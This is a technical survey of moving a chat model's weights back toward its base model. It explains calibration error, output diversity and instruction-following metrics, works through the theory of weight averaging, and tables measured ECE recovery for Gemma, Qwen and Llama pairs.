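# Output diversity and calibration when a chat model's weights are moved back toward its base model

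## The path between a base model and its chat model, and what is measured on it

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Developers usually build one in two stages. In pre-training, the network learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. It may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, because web pages also contain lists of questions. In post-training, developers train the same network further, first on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then, in most cases, with reinforcement learning or people's preferences between answers. This produces a chat model, which does roughly what a user asks. Many papers call it an instruct or aligned model.

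As a side effect of post-training, chat models tend to give nearly the same answer each time to a request with many good answers. Researchers call this concentration of probability mode collapse. Chat models also tend to put far more probability on their answers than their accuracy justifies. Both problems are much smaller in base models, which suggests moving the chat model's weights part of the way back toward the base model, a remedy that takes little compute. It is unclear whether variety and reliable confidence would return gradually or all at once as the weights move, and how quickly the model will lose its ability to follow instructions, which is the point of having a chat model.

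### Averaging two sets of weights

A model's weights are a list of numbers, often billions of them. Two models with the same architecture have lists of the same length, so anyone can average them position by position. The average may not work, though, because the units in a layer can trade places without changing the network's output, provided their connections move with them. Two networks that started from different random weights will generally have their units arranged differently, so averaging them mixes unrelated numbers. Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues (2024) therefore require both an identical architecture and a shared starting point for simple averaging in *Arcee's MergeKit*, a paper on a widely used merging library.

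A base model and its chat model meet both conditions, since post-training starts from the base weights. Post-training also often changes those weights only slightly. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) found in *Language Models are Super Mario* that supervised fine-tuning typically changes a single weight by no more than 0.002, while continued pre-training can change it by around 0.03.

The interpolation path is the line of models with weights

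W(λ) = (1 − λ) × W_base + λ × W_chat, for λ from 0 to 1.

λ is the chat model's share, so λ = 0 gives the base model and λ = 1 gives the chat model. The same formula can be written as W_base + λ × (W_chat − W_base), which adds a fraction λ of the post-training change to the base model. İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025) call this partial adaptation in *Improving INSTRUCT Models for Free* and vary λ in steps of 1/8. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2026) use steps of 1/10 in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*. Neither group has to train anything, and the averaging runs without a graphics processor.

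The intermediate models come from averaging the base and chat models' weights, not from training, so the model at λ = 0.5 is not a snapshot taken halfway through post-training. İrsoy and colleagues use it as a substitute for such snapshots because developers rarely release them. Some chat models have extra tokens in their vocabulary, for instance to mark where a user's turn begins, and the base model has no weights for these tokens to average. Among the models İrsoy and colleagues used, only Mixtral 8x22B had this problem, and they kept the chat model's weights for those tokens.

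Besides plain averaging, two other recipes appear in this literature.

SLERP (spherical linear interpolation) treats each block of weights as a vector and moves along the arc between the base and chat vectors, so that the vector does not shorten. If Ω is the angle between them, the base weights are multiplied by sin((1 − λ)Ω)/sin Ω and the chat weights by sin(λΩ)/sin Ω. For small angles, these factors are almost exactly 1 − λ and λ (at Ω = 0.05 radians and λ = 0.5, both are 0.50016). *The Thinking Spectrum* (Lan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses plain averaging when the vectors are nearly parallel.

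DARE-TIES combines two methods. DARE, introduced by Yu and colleagues, sets each weight change to zero with probability p and multiplies the remaining changes by 1/(1 − p), which keeps the expected output of a linear layer unchanged. TIES, from *TIES-Merging* (2023), trims small changes and then chooses a single direction for each weight that was increased in some fine-tuned models and decreased in others.

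With a single chat model, the weight changes have no conflicting signs to resolve. *Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning* (2024), which also merges only two models, omits the sign step for this reason. On the path from base to chat, DARE-TIES therefore amounts to plain averaging with some random noise in the weight changes, and SLERP to plain averaging with a tiny correction. Similar curves from all three methods are weaker evidence of robustness than similar curves from three substantially different methods would be.

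### Confidence and calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the example that of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Formally, a prediction made with confidence p should be correct with probability p, for every p between 0 and 1.

With finitely many predictions nobody can check this for every p, so researchers group predictions of similar confidence into bins. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins, with each bin B_m weighted by its share of the n predictions:

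ECE = Σ (|B_m| / n) × |accuracy(B_m) − confidence(B_m)|.

Suppose a model answers 100 multiple-choice questions, and three bins hold its answers.

| Confidence bin | Questions | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.33 | 20 | 0.30 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | 30 | 0.50 | 12 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.67 to 1 | 50 | 0.90 | 35 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

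The ECE is 0.13. No bin here has accuracy above its confidence, so the ECE equals the mean confidence over all questions (0.66) minus the overall accuracy (0.53).

A model can have a low ECE without being accurate. If it gives every option on a ten-option test a probability of 0.1, its confidence matches its accuracy and its ECE is zero, but it does no better than chance. Errors can also cancel within a bin when the model is overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others. Because ECE uses absolute gaps, it does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. A reliability diagram, which plots accuracy against confidence, does.

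ECE's bins can be chosen in different ways. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, list alternatives to the standard measure, including a root-mean-square version that gives large gaps more weight and an adaptive version whose bins depend on the data. *VOLTA* (2026) mentions a cumulative measure that needs no bin width. Hu and colleagues do not state their number of bins, so their ECE values are safer to compare with each other than with values from other papers. A fuller measure is log loss, the average of −log of the probability that the model gave to the true answer. Only the true distribution minimises it in expectation, as Guo and colleagues point out, so the uninformative model above would score badly.

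*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) separates three sources of confidence: likelihood-based (the probability on the answer's tokens), verbalized (a number the model writes out, such as "80% sure") and generation-based (drawn from the model's generated outputs, for example how far repeated samples agree). Likelihood is the practical choice for work on the path, because writing out a percentage on request requires following instructions. Near λ = 0, a poor verbalized score could mean either that the model is badly calibrated or that it didn't follow the request.

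The prompt format also affects calibration. Chat models normally receive their input in a chat template, fixed markup that separates the user's words from the model's. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares six models before and after instruction tuning. Tuning alone raised ECE by 0.131 on average, and applying the template raised it by another 0.027. The template has this effect without any change in weights, so if a study used it at only one end of the path, its effect would be mistaken for an effect of averaging.

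All of this applies to a single token or short answer that can be checked against a key. A page of text has no such key, and the model generates it as hundreds of tokens, each depending on the ones before it. The nearest equivalent for such text is entropy calibration, which means that the model's uncertainty about its own text (entropy) matches how poorly it predicts human text (log loss). *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) reports that instruction tuning lowers entropy and raises log loss. The two kinds of calibration need not change together, so a simple correction could calibrate a model's probabilities for answer letters without making its essays more varied.

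### Diversity of wording and diversity of ideas

Output diversity is how much repeated samples for the same prompt differ, whether in wording or in ideas. A model asked three times for a use for a brick might answer "a doorstop", "you could prop a door open with it" and "wedge it under the door so it stays put", which express one idea in different words. Or it might answer "use it as a doorstop", "use it as a bookend" and "use it as a step", which express three ideas in nearly the same words.

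Diversity measures differ in whether they capture variation in wording or in ideas. Counting distinct words or word sequences captures wording. Embedding distance, the distance between vectors meant to represent each answer's meaning, comes closer to measuring ideas, but style also affects it. The entropy of the next-token distribution reflects both and cannot separate them. Grouping answers that mean the same thing and counting the groups is the most direct measure of ideas, but a person or program has to decide which answers belong together.

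NoveltyBench, the benchmark that Hu and colleagues use, scores a model's responses to open-ended prompts in two ways. Distinctness is the number of unique ideas among the samples, and utility combines novelty with quality. The second score is needed because nonsense is very diverse. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports both scores for a range of chat models, including several sizes of Qwen3, an open-weight family from Alibaba. On the benchmark's curated prompts, the Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters reached a distinctness of 8.85 and a utility of 2.75, while the one with 8 billion reached 4.20 and 4.21. The smaller model's higher distinctness may come partly from poor answers, and a base model's may come partly from answers that stray from the request.

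Comparisons along the path must hold sampling temperature fixed, because a higher temperature flattens the next-token probabilities and so makes outputs more varied without changing the weights. More varied outputs are also not always more accurate. If 70% of people prefer tea to coffee, a model that splits its answers evenly is more diverse than people are but misrepresents their preferences. Benchmarks such as SimBench, which Hu and colleagues also use, directly measure how well a model's answers match human answers.

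For tasks with a checkable answer, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability c on each independent try, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − c)^k. A model that always solves half of a set of problems and never solves the other half has a pass@1 and a pass@10 of 0.5. A model that solves every problem with probability 0.3 has a pass@1 of only 0.3, but its pass@10 is 0.97. Pass@k therefore rewards variety only when it includes a correct answer, which is an advantage over counting distinct answers. But at large k it also rewards guessing. Picking at random among ten options, one of them correct, gives a pass@10 of 0.65. Pass@k also gives no credit for finding two different correct solutions.

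### Two ways to score instruction following

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, which uses only instructions that a simple program can verify, such as writing more than 400 words, using no commas, answering entirely in lowercase, or wrapping the output in JSON (a data format). It has 541 prompts, each with one or more instructions drawn from 25 types.

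Each check is pass or fail. The strict score checks the response as written. The loose score also accepts a response that passes after the program removes markdown asterisks, the first line or the last line, so an opening such as "Sure, here it is:" doesn't cause a failure. Loose scoring also lets some real failures through, for example when deleting a line brings an overlong answer under its word limit. Either score can be computed over instructions or over prompts, and a prompt passes only if the response obeys every instruction in it. On the strict score, GPT-4 in late 2023 obeyed 83.6% of instructions but passed 76.9% of prompts. Hu and colleagues report strict accuracy. They appear to count prompts, because there are 541 prompts and their scores for one of their main models are multiples of 1/541.

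IFEval does not measure the quality of an answer, so an essay that avoids commas as instructed passes that check even if it is entirely false. A base model also passes some checks by chance, because plenty of text is shorter than 487 words, the limit in one of the benchmark's prompts. Its score is therefore well above zero even if it follows no instructions.

AlpacaEval comes closer to measuring what users want. The model answers open-ended requests, and a judge model compares each answer with one from a reference model. İrsoy and colleagues use version 2.0, with GPT-4o as judge and an earlier GPT-4 as reference, and report a length-corrected win rate because automatic judges tend to favour long answers. They cite a rank correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena, a ranking built from human votes. An answer can be slightly worse without failing outright, so the score can show a gradual decline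 that a pass-or-fail check would miss. The score still reflects one judge's preferences, and a lower win rate could come from worse content, a less polished tone or an ignored request.

İrsoy and colleagues also did not run AlpacaEval on base models that lack a chat template. They report how many points of win rate an intermediate model has lost, but without a base score, one cannot calculate what fraction of the chat model's advantage over its base model that loss represents.

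### Recovered share and lost share

In Gemma-3-12B, an open-weight Google model with 12 billion parameters, the chat model has lost much of the base model's calibration. Hu and colleagues measured ECE on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning with up to ten options per question, and found 0.024 for the base model and 0.533 for the chat model. Both answer about 40% of the questions correctly, so by the shortcut above, the chat model's average confidence is roughly 0.93.

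The gap between the endpoints is 0.509, and it gives a natural unit. The recovered share of an intermediate model is the part of the gap that it has closed:

R(λ) = (ECE_chat − ECE(λ)) / (ECE_chat − ECE_base).

An intermediate model with an ECE of 0.28 would have a recovered share of one half. The formula works equally for a diversity score, where chat is low and base is high, since numerator and denominator both change sign. The lost share does the same for a score S of instruction following:

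L(λ) = (S_chat − S(λ)) / (S_chat − S_base).

Both shares are 0 at the chat model (λ = 1) and 1 at the base model (λ = 0). A plot with lost share on the horizontal axis and recovered share on the vertical has one point for each λ, and these points form a curve from the bottom left to the top right. On the diagonal, the model loses one percentage point of the chat model's advantage for each percentage point it recovers.

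Recovery is *early* if the curve climbs steeply at first and stays above the diagonal, so that most of the calibration or diversity returns while most of the instruction following remains. It is *late* if the curve stays near the bottom and climbs only near the right-hand edge, when little instruction following remains. The change is *smooth* if equal steps in λ move the point by similar amounts, and *abrupt* if there is a wide gap between neighbouring points. A vertical gap means an abrupt change in calibration or diversity, and a horizontal gap means one in instruction following. The points need λ labels because a line through unlabelled points would look like a steady exchange even if both quantities jumped at the same λ.

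The choice of score can change the shape of this curve even if the models stay the same. Suppose every prompt has three instructions, and a model follows each one independently with probability 0.9 at the chat end, 0.8 one step along and 0.3 at the base end. If each instruction is scored separately, the first step accounts for 0.1/0.6, or 17%, of the total drop. If a prompt passes only when all three instructions are followed, the pass rates are the cubes of those probabilities (0.729, 0.512 and 0.027), and the first step accounts for 31% of the drop. An all-or-nothing score can therefore make the loss look earlier than it is, and the recovery later.

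Noise can also look like an abrupt change. With 541 prompts and a pass rate near one half, the standard error of an IFEval score is about two percentage points, so a three-point dip at a single λ is not enough evidence of a real change. Steps of 0.1 are also too coarse to distinguish a jump from a steep slope. Lan and colleagues had this problem on a different path, between a chat model and a reasoning model, so they measured one stretch again in steps of 0.01, with twenty repetitions at each point.

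Recovered shares are also unreliable when the chat and base models have similar scores. If the two differ by one point on some measure, an ordinary fluctuation of half a point changes the share by 0.5. Shares can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1 when an intermediate model is better calibrated than the base model or follows instructions better than the chat model. For distinctness, a recovered share of 1 is not clearly the goal, because much of a base model's variety may come from answers that don't fit the request.

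## What theory predicts about the shape of the path

The models between base and chat have to work at all before it matters how quickly their calibration returns.

### Why the average still works

Researchers check this with the loss barrier. Loss is the error score that training reduces, such as log loss on text. The barrier is the largest amount by which the loss along the path exceeds a straight line between the two endpoint losses. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) defines two models as linearly mode connected if their losses are comparable and the barrier between them is close to zero.

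A shared training history usually removes the barrier. *Model soups* (2022), a paper on averaging fine-tuned models, recounts two earlier results. Frankle and colleagues trained pairs of image classifiers from the same random weights but with the data in a different order, and on a hard dataset the averaged networks did no better than guessing. When the two networks also shared the first part of their training, averaging did not reduce accuracy. Neyshabur and colleagues fine-tuned pairs from one pre-trained network, and the averages were at least as accurate as the fine-tuned networks themselves. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), networks without a shared history often have a severe barrier at the midpoint unless one network's units are first rearranged to match the other's.

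A base model and its chat model share all of their pre-training. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) argue that starting from a good pre-trained model keeps the weights from drifting far apart afterwards. Close to its starting weights, a network responds almost linearly to weight changes, and *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2022) offers this as a reason for the absence of a barrier.

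Rame and colleagues also extended the idea from supervised training to reinforcement learning. They required an averaged model's reward to be at least the average of the rewards of the two models it combines. This held when they tuned LLaMA-7B, an open-weight language model, on different rewards for tasks such as summarising news. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) relies on linear mode connectivity to justify averaging a chat model with a reasoning model. In both cases, the two models being averaged were trained from a common starting model. On the path from base to chat, one of the two models is itself the starting model, so the evidence applies only by analogy.

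Connectivity can also fail after fine-tuning. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022), image classifiers fine-tuned with a large learning rate were no longer linearly connected to their pre-trained versions, and they relied on different features of the image. *Model soups* likewise reports barriers mainly at high learning rates.

A path with no barrier could still have almost any shape, because the condition limits only how bad one measured loss can get. Calibration could come back in the first step from the chat model or in the last. The model could also lose most of its instruction following at one value of λ, even if the path has no barrier in log loss on web text.

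### Flat and sharp minima

Hu and colleagues explain recovered calibration by the shape of the loss around each model. On their account, instruction tuning pushes the model into a sharp minimum, where small weight changes raise the loss quickly, entropy is low and confidence is high. They place the base model in a flatter basin with higher entropy. Because no barrier of high loss separates the two, merging the models by averaging their weights moves the result out of the sharp minimum toward the flatter basin. Earlier work had linked flatness to better calibration. They also compare merging to Bayesian model averaging, which averages predictions over many plausible settings of the weights and so lowers confidence where those settings disagree.

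Hu and colleagues call this an interpretation and write that they "do not offer a formal mathematical theory" of why merged models can be more accurate than both parents. They cite other work for the steps of the argument and do not measure the sharpness of either minimum. Comparing their sharpness would be awkward anyway, because pre-training and post-training minimise different losses.

Work on image classifiers gives mixed support to the idea that averaging weights improves calibration by itself. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) averaged snapshots from late in a training run and got better confidence estimates. *Model soups* averaged the weights of 20 models that differed only in their random seed, and this did not improve calibration the way averaging the models' outputs did. When a chat model is averaged with its base model, a simpler explanation for better calibration is that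 the base model was well calibrated to begin with. The flat-minimum account also predicts only the direction of the change, not how much calibration returns at λ = 0.8.

### Averaging weights as averaging logits

A rough curve follows from one assumption, that outputs respond linearly to weight changes of the size post-training makes. For each possible next token the network computes a raw score, the logit, and the token's probability is proportional to exp(logit). Write z for the logits, D for W_chat − W_base, and J for the matrix of first derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights, taken at the base model. Then

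z(λ) ≈ z_base + λ × JD.

At λ = 1 the left side is z_chat, so JD ≈ z_chat − z_base. Substituting this gives

z(λ) ≈ (1 − λ) × z_base + λ × z_chat.

Averaging the weights therefore approximately averages the logits. Exponentiating both sides turns the sum into a product:

p_λ(token) ∝ p_base(token)^(1 − λ) × p_chat(token)^λ.

This is a weighted geometric mean of the two models' probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1. The log-odds between any two tokens (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities) therefore move in a straight line from the base model's value to the chat model's.

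A transformer has many nonlinear layers, so the assumption of linearity needs evidence. Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, and a step along the path changes W by λΔW and x by λΔx. The output then changes by λ(ΔW x + W Δx) + λ² ΔW Δx. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026), Wang, Liu and colleagues measured the last term, a product of two small changes, in a model trained by reinforcement learning and found it negligible. They also tracked the log-probabilities of tokens in fixed texts during training, in 13 set-ups with models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. A straight line typically accounted for more than 70% of the variation.

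The weights moved almost as linearly in those runs, so the training snapshots lay close to the straight path between start and finish. In supervised fine-tuning the weights moved less linearly, and a straight line accounted for only about 40% of their variation. The approximation could still hold there, because the interpolation path depends only on where training began and ended. But the reinforcement learning results provide little evidence about the supervised part of post-training.

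In *Continuous Language Model Interpolation yields Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation*, Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B toward both extremes of five styles, then averaged the weights of the two models for each style in varying proportions. Scores for politeness, formality and simplicity rose roughly in a straight line, while those for sentiment and humour flattened out at both ends. Logit averaging is compatible with both shapes, because a straight line in log-odds becomes an S-curve in probability over a wide range but looks nearly straight over a narrow one.

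Averaging weights and mixing logits are related but not interchangeable. Their comparison of the two used models fine-tuned on mixed data as the standard. Style scores differed from the standard's by an average of 0.051 for averaged weights and 0.109 for mixed logits.

*Model soups* derives an approximate formula for the difference. At the logits' ordinary scale, the loss with averaged weights minus the loss with averaged logits is about

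λ(1 − λ)/2 × (V − C),

where C is the curvature of the loss along the path and V is the variance, under the averaged model's own predictions, of the logit changes between the endpoints. If the logits are exactly linear in the weights, C equals V and the difference vanishes. For a given mismatch between V and C, the difference is largest at the midpoint. In tests on image classifiers the formula tracked the true difference well once the highest learning rate was left out.

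### Two worked examples

Suppose a behaviour, such as ending a list at the requested length, has log-odds of −2 in the base model and +6 in the chat model. At λ the log-odds are −2 + 8λ, and the probability is 1/(1 + exp(2 − 8λ)). Many instructions require the right choice repeatedly, so suppose also that a second task succeeds only if the behaviour occurs at each of 20 independent steps.

The calibration example is a two-option question on which the base model's confidence is 0.60 and the chat model's is 0.99. The log-odds are 0.41 and 4.60, and their midpoint, 2.50, corresponds to a confidence of 0.92. The table also lists the lost and recovered shares, with the recovered share computed on confidence.

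| λ | One step succeeds | Lost share | All 20 steps succeed | Lost share | Confidence | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.998 | 0% | 0.95 | 0% | 0.99 | 0% |
| 0.75 | 0.98 | 2% | 0.70 | 27% | 0.97 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 13% | 0.08 | 92% | 0.92 | 17% |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 57% | under 0.001 | 100% | 0.81 | 46% |
| 0 | 0.12 | 100% | under 0.001 | 100% | 0.60 | 100% |

Because the averaging is on the log scale, overconfidence should fade slowly at first, with only a sixth of the excess confidence gone halfway to the base model. Choosing between the two models by coin toss for each question would give a mean confidence of 0.795 and remove exactly half of the excess. The prediction fits poorly for Gemma-3-12B, where Hu and colleagues found that ECE falls most in the first step away from the chat model.

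How quickly instruction following is lost depends on how many choices have to go right. The single step loses about as much as calibration recovers, which puts it near the diagonal. The 20-step task has almost entirely failed by the midpoint, so for that task recovery is late. The result also depends on how firmly post-training fixed the behaviour. If the chat model's log-odds were +12 instead of +6, the probability that all 20 steps succeed would still be 0.87 at the midpoint. Real steps also depend on each other, since one mistake in a text can make the next more likely.

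These curves are continuous, but the way the model generates text can make its output change abruptly. Under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, the behaviour in the first example would always occur above λ = 0.25 and never below it. A benchmark score can still change smoothly because it averages over many prompts that switch at different values of λ.

### Why this is not the same as raising the temperature

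Sampling at temperature T divides the chat model's logits by T, which makes each probability proportional to p_chat^(1/T). Mixing with the base model at λ = 1/T raises the chat probabilities to the same power but also multiplies them by p_base^(1 − λ). The two operations would be identical if the base model gave every token the same probability. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) works through this special case, in which the mixture reduces to an ordinary softmax. Raising the temperature therefore moves the chat model toward a uniform distribution over tokens, while mixing moves it toward the base model's distribution, which favors plausible continuations.

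Suppose three tokens could come next: the chat model's most likely token, a good alternative and a nonsensical one. The chat model gives them probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and the base model gives them 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. At λ = 0.5 the mixture gives 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. At temperature 2 the chat model alone gives 0.83, 0.08 and 0.08. Both methods make the good alternative eight or nine times as likely as it was under the chat model, but the higher temperature also makes the nonsensical token eight times as likely.

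Changing the temperature also leaves the order of the options unchanged, so it can improve calibration but not accuracy, as Hu and colleagues note. Mixing weights can change which option comes first, but close to an endpoint the two methods may be hard to tell apart. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) averaged small image classifiers that they had trained separately and then aligned. About a tenth of the way along the path, the logits were almost a constant multiple of those of the nearer endpoint, as they would be after a temperature change. Accuracy still rose by 0.18 percentage points on average in the widest networks they tabulate, which rescaling alone cannot achieve. Moving the same fraction of the way toward random weights produced no gain.

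### The link to the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning from human preferences usually maximises a reward r minus a penalty for straying from a reference model. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio of the new model's probabilities to the reference model's over answers drawn from the new model. Suppose for now that the reference is the base model. The best possible distribution over answers y is then

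p*(y) = p_base(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Dymetman's note contains a short proof. For any distribution q, the quantity to maximise can be rewritten as

E_q[r] − β KL(q‖p_base) = β log Z − β KL(q‖p*).

The first term on the right does not depend on q. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the maximum is at q = p*.

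If training reaches this optimum, the geometric mean simplifies:

p_base^(1 − λ) × (p_base × exp(r/β))^λ = p_base × exp(λr/β).

This has the same form as before, with 1/β replaced by λ/β. The model at λ = 0.5 is therefore the one that training with twice the penalty would have produced. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) derived this result to try out penalties without retraining, and *DeRaDiff* (2026) applies it to image generators.

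The formula generalizes the slow start in the examples. The mean reward never falls on the way from base to chat, and it rises at a rate of Var(r)/β, where Var(r) is the variance of the reward over the model's own answers. If nearly all of a chat model's answers earn the same reward, this variance is small, so the first steps back toward the base model lower its mean reward only slightly. Dymetman also shows that each distribution of this form is the closest to the base, in KL divergence, of all distributions with the same mean reward. The path is therefore an efficient way to trade reward for closeness to the base model, but closeness in this sense doesn't guarantee calibration or diversity.

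Liu and colleagues tested the formula by mixing logits and comparing the results with retrained models. In a toy summarisation task that rewarded only lengths from 40 to 50, the mixed and retrained models earned similar rewards and wrote summaries of similar length. They then retrained Zephyr-7B, an open-weight chat model, with twice the original penalty. It scored 7.23 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions graded by GPT-4, slightly below the original's 7.37. When they averaged Zephyr's weights instead of its logits, the method still worked, but less well.

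### Where the simple picture fails

The reference model in Liu and colleagues' experiments was a supervised fine-tuned model rather than a base model, as is usual in this kind of training. On the path from base to chat, the mixture is then proportional to p_base^(1 − λ) × p_SFT^λ × exp(λr/β), where p_SFT is the supervised model. Lowering λ weakens the effect of supervised fine-tuning along with the reward, so no single penalty describes the result. One can still treat log(p_chat/p_base) as an implied reward, but it includes everything the model learned from example answers, such as where a reply should end, as well as what the developer chose to reward.

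Training may also miss its optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards that only mark an answer as valid or invalid. It argues that if β is small and the network cannot represent the ideal distribution, training tends to settle on a few valid answers because the network can easily learn to repeat them. Mixing such a chat model with its base still brings back other answers, but it does not reproduce the result of training with a larger β, which might have prevented the collapse.

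Large weight changes undermine the linear assumption. Some evidence comes from setting λ above 1, where the formula would give a model trained with a weaker penalty. Hu and colleagues did this with Gemma-3-12B, and its IFEval accuracy fell from 75% at λ = 1.1 to 10% at λ = 2. The drop could have causes other than nonlinearity, because Liu and colleagues also got incoherent text at high λ when they mixed logits directly.

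The last gap is that the KL result concerns probabilities of complete answers, while Liu and colleagues mix one token at a time because normalising over every possible answer is intractable. The two methods can give different probabilities. Suppose both models open with A or B with equal probability. After A, they agree completely on what follows. After B, the base model continues with x 90% of the time and y 10% of the time, and the chat model does the reverse. Mixing token by token at λ = 0.5 leaves the probability of A at 0.5. Mixing whole answers raises it to 0.625, because the geometric mean shrinks the probability of answers on which the models disagree. A model with averaged weights also generates one token at a time, so 0.5 is the better prediction for it.

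## Calibration measured along the path of released models

Hu and colleagues found that as λ falls from 1, calibration error usually falls fastest in the first tenth of the path. If averaging weights simply averaged logits, the chat model's overconfidence would instead fade slowly at first. Their study seems to be the only published one that follows calibration all the way from base models to the chat models developers released.

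They built nine intermediate models, at λ = 0.1 to 0.9, for each of seven pairs: Gemma-3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion, and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. They measured ECE on three benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has questions from 14 fields. GPQA has graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry that non-experts struggle with even when they can search the web. BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) has 23 reasoning tasks, such as logical deduction.

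Solved examples in a prompt show a base model what form the answer should take, so it can do the task without following an instruction. The prompt contained five solved examples for MMLU-Pro, three for BBH and none for GPQA.

### How confidence comes from the answer options

In tests like these the model doesn't write out an answer. The evaluation software reads the probability that the model gives to each option, and the most probable option counts as its choice. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, give the usual formula:

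confidence in option j = P(j) / Σ P(k), summed over all options k.

Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.30, B 0.10, and C and D 0.05 each. The other 0.50 goes to tokens that aren't options, such as the first word of a polite opening. The model's confidence in A is A's probability divided by the total for the four options, 0.30/0.50 = 0.60, so it doesn't show how much probability went to other tokens.

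Hu and colleagues don't give their formula for ECE, but their results imply that it includes only the top option for each question. Their chat models reach an ECE of 0.64. If the formula included all ten options, ECE could not exceed 0.2, because a question's ten probabilities sum to at most 1 and only one option is correct.

Nearly all of this error is excess confidence. On GPQA, mean confidence rises from about 40% in the Gemma-3 base models to over 90% in the chat models, while accuracy barely changes (from 34.7% to 33.6% for the 12-billion-parameter model). That chat model's accuracy (0.336) and ECE (0.597) add up to 0.93, in line with the mean confidence above 90%, as expected if it were overconfident at every level of confidence.

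### The curves

The table gives ECE on MMLU-Pro for models merged with SLERP, the study's main method.

| Model | λ = 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.642 | 0.527 | 0.399 | 0.272 | 0.163 | 0.063 | 0.024 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.533 | 0.430 | 0.352 | 0.265 | 0.173 | 0.079 | 0.024 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.478 | 0.341 | 0.284 | 0.219 | 0.156 | 0.077 | 0.037 |
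| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.326 | 0.172 | 0.136 | 0.113 | 0.089 | 0.065 | 0.055 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.469 | 0.267 | 0.182 | 0.122 | 0.079 | 0.052 | 0.044 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.451 | 0.277 | 0.192 | 0.148 | 0.110 | 0.074 | 0.063 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.191 | 0.064 | 0.054 | 0.049 | 0.052 | 0.055 | 0.059 |

After the first step, the Gemma curves are nearly straight. In the 12-billion-parameter model, each later step of 0.1 lowers ECE by 0.035 to 0.055. The Qwen curves flatten as they approach the base model. Llama recovers almost all of its lost calibration in the first tenth of the path, and its ECE barely changes after that.

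The results for all three benchmarks are shown below as recovered shares. Linear recovery would give 10% at λ = 0.9 and 50% at λ = 0.5.

| Model | MMLU-Pro, 0.9 | MMLU-Pro, 0.5 | GPQA, 0.9 | GPQA, 0.5 | BBH, 0.9 | BBH, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 19% | 60% | 16% | 52% | 22% | 68% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 20% | 53% | 23% | 59% | 21% | 59% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 31% | 59% | 26% | 62% | 28% | 67% |
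| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 57% | 79% | 7% | 47% | 40% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 48% | 82% | −20% | 44% | 21% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45% | 78% | 36% | 66% | 19% | 53% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 108% | 92% | 94% | 72% | 94% |

The first tenth of the path brings the largest improvement on 19 of these 21 curves. Both exceptions are small Qwen models on GPQA. For one of them, Qwen2.5-3B, ECE rises from 0.347 to 0.379 before it falls. The gap between base and chat is small for both (0.130 and 0.164), so their shares are less reliable than most.

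### What happens in the first tenth

The drop is much larger than the logit-averaging model predicts. On GPQA, Gemma-3-12B has a mean confidence of about 0.93 at the chat end and 0.39 at the base end. For a question with those two confidences, moving a tenth of the way from chat to base in log-odds gives 0.91. The measured mean confidence at λ = 0.9 is at most 0.80, because it can't exceed the sum of accuracy and ECE.

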